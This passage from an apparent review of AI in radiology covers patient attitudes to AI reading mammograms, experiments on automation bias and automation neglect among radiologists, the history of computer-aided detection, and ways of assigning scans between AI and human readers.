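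Unfamiliarity with AI is not a straightforward reason for distrust. Norwegian women who said they knew a lot about AI were far more likely to trust it to assess mammograms independently (odds ratio 6.8). As in Dallas, this association doesn't show that knowledge creates trust, and several of the Victorian Enthusiasts had little technical knowledge. One of the Guardians, who had worked in information technology, worried about hacking because of what she knew.

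The Dublin results suggest that education makes people less likely to be neutral about AI in radiology. Singh and colleagues compared patients who had qualifications beyond secondary school with those who didn't, adjusting for age, interest in AI and experience of breast cancer. Among the better educated, the ratio of "agree" to neutral answers about a radiologist and AI reading together was 2.33 times as high, and the ratio of "disagree" to neutral answers about AI reading alone was 2.10 times as high. Teaching patients about AI might therefore increase both support for using it alongside a radiologist and opposition to using it alone.

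### When AI is the more accurate reader

Doubts about the software don't seem to be the only reason women want a radiologist. Singh and colleagues found that 66.1% of the Dublin patients would still prefer a radiologist even if AI were shown to be more accurate, and 75.4% would if AI were more efficient.

This result suggests that accuracy isn't the whole reason, but doesn't prove it. Some patients may not have believed that the AI was more accurate, and answered about AI as they imagined it. Others may have wanted a radiologist as well as the AI, since the question didn't distinguish this from wanting a radiologist instead. Women who wanted both were still seeking the most accurate result, which would be sensible if the two miss different cancers. The 66.1% probably also includes women who wanted a less accurate radiologist in place of the AI, and so cared more about something other than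 accuracy.

The Australian experiment can partly separate them because it measured how each role for AI affected a programme's appeal. The AI's accuracy ranged from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them, and each percentage point added 0.022 to the programme's appeal. Going from the lowest accuracy to the highest therefore adds 0.55, which more than offsets replacing one radiologist (−0.300). It does not quite offset using AI for triage (−0.628), and it makes up less than half of the loss from AI reading alone (−1.153).

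Even for the group most averse to AI, the same improvement in accuracy is worth about 0.48, which slightly exceeds their dislike of replacing one reader (−0.417) but is far smaller than their dislike of AI alone (−2.957). On these estimates, most women would accept sufficiently accurate AI in place of one of two radiologists, but many would not accept AI alone at any level of accuracy that Pearce and colleagues offered them.

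The Stockholm women said something similar. Many would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists did, but they still thought a human added something that AI might never have.

### Whether experience would change the answers

Nearly all of these women were judging something they had never used, and they might feel differently once they had, since people often accept a technology after it becomes routine. The survey results don't rule this out, and the interviews contain some evidence for it.

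Omori and colleagues saw several women change their minds within a single conversation. Yvonne, 81, said at first that she would rather have a human, but by the end of her focus group she had "no problem at all" with the computer. Julie, 69, remained uneasy but thought more explanation might persuade her. Liz, 74, did not change her mind. Barbara, 70, became less opposed when the interviewer told her the project was a response to the shortage of radiologists and involved no profit-driven company, then more opposed when the discussion turned to privacy.

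Nobody checked whether these changes lasted beyond the session. One of the three facilitators was a surgeon who worked in the screening programme, and participants may have wanted to agree with her or with each other. Some of the support also rested on mistaken beliefs. Karen, 66, liked the idea that computers don't make mistakes. Sharon, 73, assumed that AI wouldn't be on the market unless it was of the highest quality, but the American approval process, for example, doesn't require that. Support based on such beliefs could collapse after a well-publicised failure.

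Ticking a box may be an even less stable guide to people's preferences. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* (Carter, Carolan and colleagues, 2023), women voted on which features of screening AI they cared about most and least. In discussion, they often qualified or contradicted their votes, and the researchers warn against treating the tallies as reliable measures of preference.

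The Stockholm interviews come closest to testing how experience with AI affects attitudes, because AI was already helping to read the women's mammograms. The women said they wouldn't opt out of screening that used it, and Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening. But the Stockholm women still wanted a radiologist involved. They had experienced AI only alongside humans, so their answers are little evidence of how they would feel after years of AI reading alone. Only 16 of the 63 women the researchers approached agreed to an interview, and those 16 had unusually high trust in health care.

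More information could also reduce support. Most of the Stockholm women expected AI to be free of errors, and Australian women in earlier studies expected it to outperform existing screening before it was introduced. Pearce and colleagues modelled a programme that introduced AI once it was more accurate than 62% of radiologists, a figure they took from a 2019 study. They predicted that attendance among previously screened women would be 21.9% lower than if the programme waited until AI was more accurate than every radiologist.

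## How wrong AI suggestions mislead radiologists

Most of the women in these surveys wanted a radiologist involved in reading their mammogram. One reason to involve a radiologist is to catch the AI's mistakes, but when researchers tested this by giving radiologists wrong suggestions, many followed them. How often this happens in clinics is much less certain.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to research on aviation. The bias can cause two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an error of commission by acting on a false alarm, such as by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked harmless tissue. An error of omission happens when the software marks nothing and the radiologist misses a cancer they would otherwise have found.

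A radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion doesn't necessarily show automation bias. A faint cancer is hard for both software and people to detect, so the radiologist might have missed it even without the AI. To tell whether the AI caused the error, researchers need to know how the radiologist would have read the same scan alone, and not every experiment measures this.

### Wrong grades in Cologne

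The best-known experiment, led from University Hospital Cologne, appeared in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The main grades run from 1 (normal) to 5 (very probably cancer).

Each mammogram came with a suggested grade from a simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was real. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

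| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The average inexperienced radiologist correctly graded two or three of the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion, and the average very experienced one correctly graded five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch said there that he had expected the less experienced radiologists to follow wrong suggestions, but was surprised that the experts did too.

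Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that they were also less confident in their own grades. They had good reason to defer to the software, because they were unsure of their own judgement and it had just been right ten times in a row.

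These figures show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but they don't measure the harm in practice. Sánchez points out that the system's error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of AI in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients.

The same radiologists read different mammograms with the right and wrong suggestions, so some of the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% could reflect harder images. Neither figure shows how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

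Requiring the exact grade is also a strict test. A radiologist who gives a 5 when the correct grade is 4 has made an error, but the woman would normally have a biopsy either way.

### How often AI can be wrong before it does harm

Even taken at face value, the Cologne results don't imply that radiologists are better off without AI. That depends on how often it is wrong. If a radiologist's accuracy is *a* with right advice and *w* with wrong advice, and the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then

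accuracy = a(1 − e) + w·e.

Advice stops helping when this falls to the radiologist's unaided accuracy, *u*. Solving for the error rate gives a break-even point of

e = (a − u) / (a − w).

The Cologne figures include *a* and *w* but not *u*, so the last column of this table is based on the assumption that every group would have graded 75% of the mammograms correctly without advice.

| Experience | Accuracy if AI is wrong 5% of the time | Accuracy if AI is wrong 30% of the time | Break-even error rate |
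|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 77% | 62% | 8% |
| Moderately experienced | 78% | 64% | 11% |
| Very experienced | 80% | 71% | 20% |

All three groups would do worse with the AI than alone if its error rate were 30%, as in the main part of the experiment, but slightly better if it were 5%.

The break-even points depend heavily on the assumption that every radiologist would be 75% accurate without AI, which is unlikely because experience presumably helps. If the very experienced radiologists would have graded 80% correctly alone and the inexperienced 65%, the break-even points become 6% and 25%. A lower AI error rate would then be enough to make the experts less accurate, because they gain less from correct suggestions. The calculation also treats *a* and *w* as fixed, but radiologists who kept catching the AI's mistakes would probably trust it less.

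In screening, an average error rate can hide the errors that matter most. An AI that performed like the imaginary reader in the first section would be wrong about only 3% of all women but miss one cancer in five. A radiologist using it could easily make fewer errors overall and still miss more cancers, so a screening programme needs to calculate the AI's effect on errors separately for women with and without cancer.

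### False alarms in brain scans

A study in Munich avoided two of the main weaknesses of the Cologne experiment by using real software and having radiologists read the same scans with and without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, and in each session they had AI for one set of scans but not the other.

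The false alarms strongly influenced the three inexperienced radiologists. Without AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm where the software had raised a false alarm. With AI, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certain readings to 14, a difference that could be due to chance, and the three very experienced ones stayed at 19.

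This is a more encouraging result for experts than Cologne's, though three people are too few to settle the matter.

AI still improved the readings overall. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%, while the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. The inexperienced radiologists gained the most, finding 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few readings the drop could be due to chance. They were also the ones the false alarms misled, so the same radiologists can benefit from AI and be susceptible to automation bias.

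The balance would be different in ordinary practice, where few patients have an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues consider software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, and assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm. About 16% of all scans would then produce a false alarm, and only about one alarm in ten would be real (Kim and colleagues say one in nine). Even if radiologists followed up only a modest share of the false alarms, they could order many unnecessary scans.

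Some radiologists might order follow-up scans without believing the AI. Two participants said they would feel compelled to follow up its alarms for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. The patient would then have the same unnecessary test as when a radiologist wrongly trusts the AI, although this isn't automation bias in the usual sense.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of their radiologists assumed that its makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about misses, an attitude that would make an error of omission more likely.

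### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme for errors of omission in mammography.

The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 false alarms.

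Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader found 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. All of these readers were qualified and most had long experience, so experience evidently doesn't prevent errors of omission.

On mammograms where the AI raised false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, the opposite of the effect in Munich. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did when the AI displayed three prompts, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

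The order of the readings could also explain both results. All the readers worked without AI first, so if they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms regardless of the software.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports eye-tracking results in which the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, and then only slightly. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections.

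If the 32-point fall is real, its effect on a screening programme depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it misses 20%, the fall would lower overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, and radiologists would need to gain eight points on the other 80% of cancers to make up for it. If it misses 10%, they would need to gain about 3.6 points on the other 90%. A study publicised by RSNA (2025) found that AI improved radiologists' accuracy in detecting breast cancer, so gains are possible.

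Taib and colleagues advise developers to set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding prompts, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. The two aims conflict, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to mark more areas.

### X-rays and a poor AI

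An experiment with radiographers shows that comparing right and wrong AI advice on different cases can be misleading. Radiographers take the images, and some in Britain also report on them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each assessed three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these examinations.

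| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy after all AI feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |

Compared with their own unaided answers, participants were considerably more accurate after seeing a correct AI diagnosis and somewhat less accurate after seeing a wrong one, although only the gain was statistically significant. Their final accuracy was only five points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong, because they had found the examinations that the AI got wrong much easier to begin with. The gap in Cologne could also be too large or too small if the examinations that the AI got right and wrong there differed in difficulty.

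Wrong advice cost students 9.6 points and qualified radiographers 4.3, which again suggests that experience offers some protection.

On these figures, the AI would have to be wrong about 74% of the time before it did more harm than good (13.4 ÷ 18.2). No hospital should adopt that error rate as a standard. The participants had a lot to gain from the AI because, working alone, they were only 52% accurate on a yes-or-no question. Many were students, and 43% used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to looking for fractures.

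### Remedies

Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The Cologne experiment didn't test any of these, but other studies provide some evidence on the first two.

Confidence scores help only if they are lower when the AI is wrong. In the radiography experiment, the AI displayed a score with each diagnosis, and for one patient with an abnormality it showed 99.3% confidence that there was none.

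A team that includes Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, has tried to keep wrong AI suggestions from misleading radiologists by telling them when the AI is unreliable. Their system sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group that radiologists should judge for themselves. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that radiologists had a sensitivity of 61.7% alone, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the new system (93% in the article's summary). Specificity did not differ significantly.

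This is a large improvement, but the results come from a conference presentation, and Bahl called for larger studies. Radiologists reading alone had a negative predictive value of 66.4%, compared with more than 99% in ordinary screening, so probably about half of the test mammograms showed cancer. The figures also combine all the cases, so they don't show whether radiologists became better at rejecting wrong suggestions or received better ones.

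Explanations have a weaker record. The usual kind is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. In the radiography experiment, heatmaps reduced accuracy on examinations with an abnormality from 65.9% to 57.6%, before the AI's written diagnosis raised it to 72.4%. The simulated system in Cologne also displayed heatmaps, and radiologists still followed it. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes research suggesting that doctors may rely too heavily on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray. A heatmap shows where the AI found something but not whether it was right, so it can make a mistake look more convincing.

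Researchers have only partly tested training as a safeguard against wrong AI suggestions, and not in radiology. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

Physicians who received wrong AI suggestions reasoned less accurately despite taking the course. Because every physician had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

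A training course might work better if it included cases the AI gets wrong. The Cologne radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and the Munich radiologists with five correct examples, so both groups learned to trust the software just before it misled them. Rainey and colleagues recommend showing new users the AI's mistakes, as does Wu (2026) in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. Wu adds that trainees also need practice without AI, or they may never learn to notice its mistakes, but acknowledges that researchers still need to study whether such changes work.

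Experienced doctors may need that practice too. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, who look for bowel growths that can become cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

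The simplest remedy is for radiologists to read the scan before they see the AI's result. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest protection and advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI to learn where it fails. Reading first ensures that radiologists form an independent opinion, which the kind of decision support used in Dallas may not do.

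Independence probably matters whether the other reader is AI or a person. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was labeled as coming from a human expert as when it was labeled as coming from AI.

Reading the scan first does not fully protect against wrong AI advice. Participants in the radiography experiment all gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and wrong advice still changed some correct answers. A radiologist who has committed to an opinion may also be slower to accept a correction when the AI is right. The order does seem to matter, since Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* reports that how effective one ultrasound system was depended on how it fitted into the radiologist's workflow.

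Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist who studies how jurors judge radiologists, told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off because reading a scan twice takes longer but reduces legal liability. The Munich radiologists, who were told to look at the AI's marks first, saved an average of 43 seconds a scan.

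## When AI assistance did not improve radiologists' accuracy

Experiments on automation bias focus on what happens when AI is wrong. Whether AI helps overall also depends on how radiologists respond when it is right, and on how many false alarms they have to dismiss. Software did not raise radiologists' average accuracy in two well-studied cases, American mammography from the late 1990s onwards and a chest X-ray experiment with more recent AI.

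### Early computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an early form of decision support, searched mammograms for patterns that can indicate cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. This was a sensible idea because most radiology errors come from failing to notice an abnormality.

The software did not improve the radiologists' accuracy because it marked most mammograms, whether or not the woman had cancer. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on 120 screening mammograms that had originally been called normal, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms from women without cancer. With its help, the radiologists flagged 42.1% of the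 cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%.

CAD spread through American clinics anyway, largely because insurers paid for it. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, but radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). In 2002, Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using the software on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year across all insurers.

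The early studies that supported computer-aided detection (CAD) were mostly laboratory tests of whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. Results from ordinary clinics were much less favourable. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues, which found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD than without it. At the seven clinics in the study that adopted the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could have been due to chance.

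Fenton's study covered 1998 to 2002, when clinics still used film and radiologists were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked at 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them had used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy, even after the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. Radiologists using CAD did find slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without CAD), but no more invasive cancers.

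Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists, and it raises the possibility that CAD caused them to miss cancers. An earlier experiment cited by Lehman and colleagues could explain how, because radiologists in it were less likely to act on a visible abnormality if CAD had not marked it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, however, because the result comes from a subgroup and the radiologists may have used CAD for the harder mammograms.

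### One reader with CAD against two readers

The British trial CADET II gave a much more favourable result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women at three centres in England. Most had their mammograms read both by ordinary double reading and, separately, by one person with CAD. Of 227 cancers, double reading found 199 and the single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

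| Study | Without CAD | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with one reader and CAD | Recall rate without CAD | Recall rate with one reader and CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, US clinics that adopted CAD | One reader | 80.4% | 84.0% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, US | One reader | 87.3% | 85.3% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| CADET II, England | Two readers | 87.7% | 87.2% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

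The American studies tested whether one reader does better with CAD than alone, while CADET II tested whether one reader with CAD can match two readers. CADET II had no group in which one person read without CAD, so it can't show directly how much the software contributed.

*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* cites several studies in which double reading found 4% to 14% more cancers than single reading. If that held in the trial, one person reading alone would have found roughly 175 to 191 of the cancers, and CAD would account for 7 to 23 of the 198. CAD may have added almost nothing if these readers were nearly as good alone as in pairs.

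The readers also worked in different conditions. American radiologists were already recalling around one woman in ten, two to three times the English rate, so they had less to gain from software that prompts more recalls. The English readers knew they were in a trial and that the software was taking the place of a colleague, which may have led them to take its marks more seriously. American radiologists saw the marks routinely, on every mammogram, for years.

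On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues give, computer-aided detection (CAD) would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss thousands of marks will probably dismiss some of the useful ones too. This would explain why recalls rose in Fenton's study, when CAD was new, but were no higher with CAD in Lehman's.

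This generation of CAD is now obsolete. Engineers largely chose which features it looked for, whereas the AI that clinics buy today learns them, and many current systems can sort scans as well as mark them. The CAD results are therefore weak evidence about how accurate current AI is.

The CAD results are useful evidence about how to introduce AI. Laboratory tests made CAD look useful, and insurers paid for it for more than a decade before a study as large as Lehman's showed that it wasn't helping. In a commentary on Lehman's results that MDedge published in adapted form, Fenton argued that Congress should end Medicare coverage of CAD, and that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice. Few of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared since then would meet that standard.

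### The chest X-ray experiment

False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because assistance can also fail when the AI outperforms most of its users. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first issued in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford University's hospital. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. For each patient, it estimated the probability of each of several conditions.

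The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. They used a slider to give their own probability for each condition, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four ways, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without AI.

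Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used expert opinion as the standard. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York assessed every patient, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could be wrong.

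The main analysis covered two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The researchers measured how well each reader separated patients with a condition from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added information to the AI's.

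Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. They also took about 4% longer. Access to the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average hid gains in some cases and losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. AI assistance also helped when radiologists had been unsure on their own, but reduced their accuracy when they had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

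Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results, and as a group they performed about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays. The participants also didn't dismiss the AI as useless. All had seen 50 examples of its output beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

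### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own. Their model uses the odds that a condition is present. If *O* is the radiologist's odds before seeing the AI, and *L* is the factor by which the AI's prediction should change them, the radiologist's final odds, *F*, are given by

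log F = d · log O + b · log L.

A radiologist who weighed everything correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.88 for *d* and 0.26 for *b*, so the radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter of the weight it should have had. If a radiologist thinks a condition is as likely as not, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by ten, the correct probability is 91%. With a *b* of 0.26, the odds less than double and the radiologist estimates 65%.

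Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Automation neglect alone would not have cancelled out the benefit of the AI. If a radiologist moves only a quarter of the way towards the right answer, any decision that changes as a result should still change for the better.

Treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence can make a radiologist's decision worse, because the prediction comes from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI analyses the same shadow and gives 40%. That is far above the 10% for patients in general, so it looks like further evidence of disease, and on the estimated weights the radiologist would raise the estimate to about 69%. But if the AI would normally give 60% or more for a shadow this suspicious, its 40% is a reason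 for the radiologist to lower the estimate.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern appears in the data. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with AI than without it, although correct use of the same information would have lowered them on average. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding, and found that they revised downwards when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

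Radiologists can give AI too little weight overall and still be misled when it is wrong, because any weight given to a wrong suggestion moves their answer in the wrong direction. So radiologists in this experiment could underuse AI even though those in Cologne followed many wrong suggestions. The Cologne radiologists also saw a definite grade, while Agarwal's saw a probability, which is easier to discount and harder to interpret.

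Radiologists may neglect an AI's findings less as they get used to the system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected the AI's finding in 30% of the cases it flagged. By the second year, they rejected it in 12%.

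This could mean the radiologists had learned to trust an accurate system, or that they had started checking it less carefully. Their agreement with the AI isn't enough to tell which, since some of the early rejections were presumably correct. Patient mortality didn't change while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. That is mildly reassuring about safety, but mortality is a crude measure of radiologists' accuracy.

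### Assigning each scan to AI or to a radiologist

If radiologists are bad at combining AI's opinion with their own, one option is to stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of handling each case: AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. They used the AI's prediction to choose among them. They treated the AI as free and looked for the assignment with the lowest combined cost of errors and radiologists' time.

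If radiologists used AI perfectly, it would be best to let AI handle alone the cases where it was confident enough that a radiologist's time wasn't worth the cost, and to have radiologists read the rest with AI. No radiologist would read a case without AI, because extra information can't hurt a person who uses it correctly.

With real radiologists, the best way to assign cases was to send most to either AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. A radiologist adds little when the AI is confident, and does better without seeing its prediction when the AI is uncertain. The system that Bahl's team tested on mammograms handles uncertain cases similarly.

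Agarwal and colleagues say the recommendation depends on how well radiologists use AI. If radiologists learned to use it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so better training could reverse the conclusion. The recommendation also depends on the value of avoiding a missed diagnosis compared with saving an hour of a radiologist's time, which is partly an ethical question.

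A chest X-ray can show many conditions, so letting AI rule out one also saves little time if a radiologist still has to look for the others. The cases came from one hospital, none of the patients had an earlier X-ray for comparison, and CheXpert dates from 2019. A newer system might strengthen the case for AI alone by being confident more often, or weaken it by presenting results in a way that radiologists find easier to use.

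The proposal also conflicts with public opinion, because it would leave some patients with no human reader, which two-thirds of the Dublin patients rejected. But some forms of second reading could still help. The formula that scored 0.88 used a radiologist's opinion formed without AI, which suggests that AI and a radiologist can do better together if each reads independently and something other than the radiologist's intuition combines the results. Arbitration is one way to do this, though the experiment didn't test it.

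### Who benefits from assistance

An average effect near zero could mean that AI helps some radiologists and harms others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data on 140 of the radiologists from the same experiment and 15 chest findings. They measured error as the difference, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the probability a radiologist gave for a finding and the probability the experts gave.

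Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. With AI, individual results ranged from improving by 1.4 points to getting worse by 1.3. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, they ranged from improving by 5.6 points to getting worse by 8.9.

A hospital would want to give AI to the radiologists it helps, but Yu and colleagues could not predict who they were from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The group predicted to benefit more did no better than the other group. In the Munich experiment, inexperienced radiologists did gain the most, but there were only three of them.

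Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either, although a careless analysis of the same data suggests that they do. A radiologist who does badly on a set of X-rays partly by chance will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI, and a researcher who compares the two readings will credit AI with the improvement. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, the apparent advantage for weaker radiologists was no longer statistically significant. Other studies that report the largest gains among the weakest readers may also have mistaken chance improvement for an effect of AI.

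The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more than any characteristic of the radiologists. Radiologists benefited less when the AI's prediction was further from the experts' view, both across all findings combined and for half of the findings individually. Agarwal and colleagues say that radiologists who judge their own accuracy more realistically may gain more from AI, citing a 2026 study by Martin that found this. A hospital could test for this trait, and years of experience would be a poor substitute for the test.

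AI may not close the gap in accuracy between junior and senior doctors, even when both use it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a review that pooled earlier studies, junior doctors with AI were less accurate than senior doctors with AI once the analysis adjusted for the type of scan.

### A study in which assistance helped

Assistance does help in some experiments, as it did in Munich. A larger recent example tested detection of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. A small pneumothorax is easy to miss because it may appear on an X-ray only as a very thin line. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested 231 doctors working in emergency departments in Türkiye, where they are often the first to read a chest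 X-ray. About half were general practitioners, and none took part as radiologists.

Each doctor looked at 20 X-rays. Ten showed a pneumothorax, and five of those were subtle. For each X-ray, the doctors said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then looked at the same image with the AI's result and said whether they would order a CT scan. The share of subtle cases that doctors "captured" rose from 54.8% to 85.0%.

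The real gain is probably smaller. Cırıl and colleagues counted a case as captured if the doctor either recognised the pneumothorax at the start or ordered a CT after seeing the AI's result. A doctor who was right at first and then switched to a wrong answer still counted as right, so the figure could not fall after doctors saw the AI's result. It also rose when a doctor who was unsure at first ordered a CT after seeing the AI's result, even if the doctor would have ordered one anyway.

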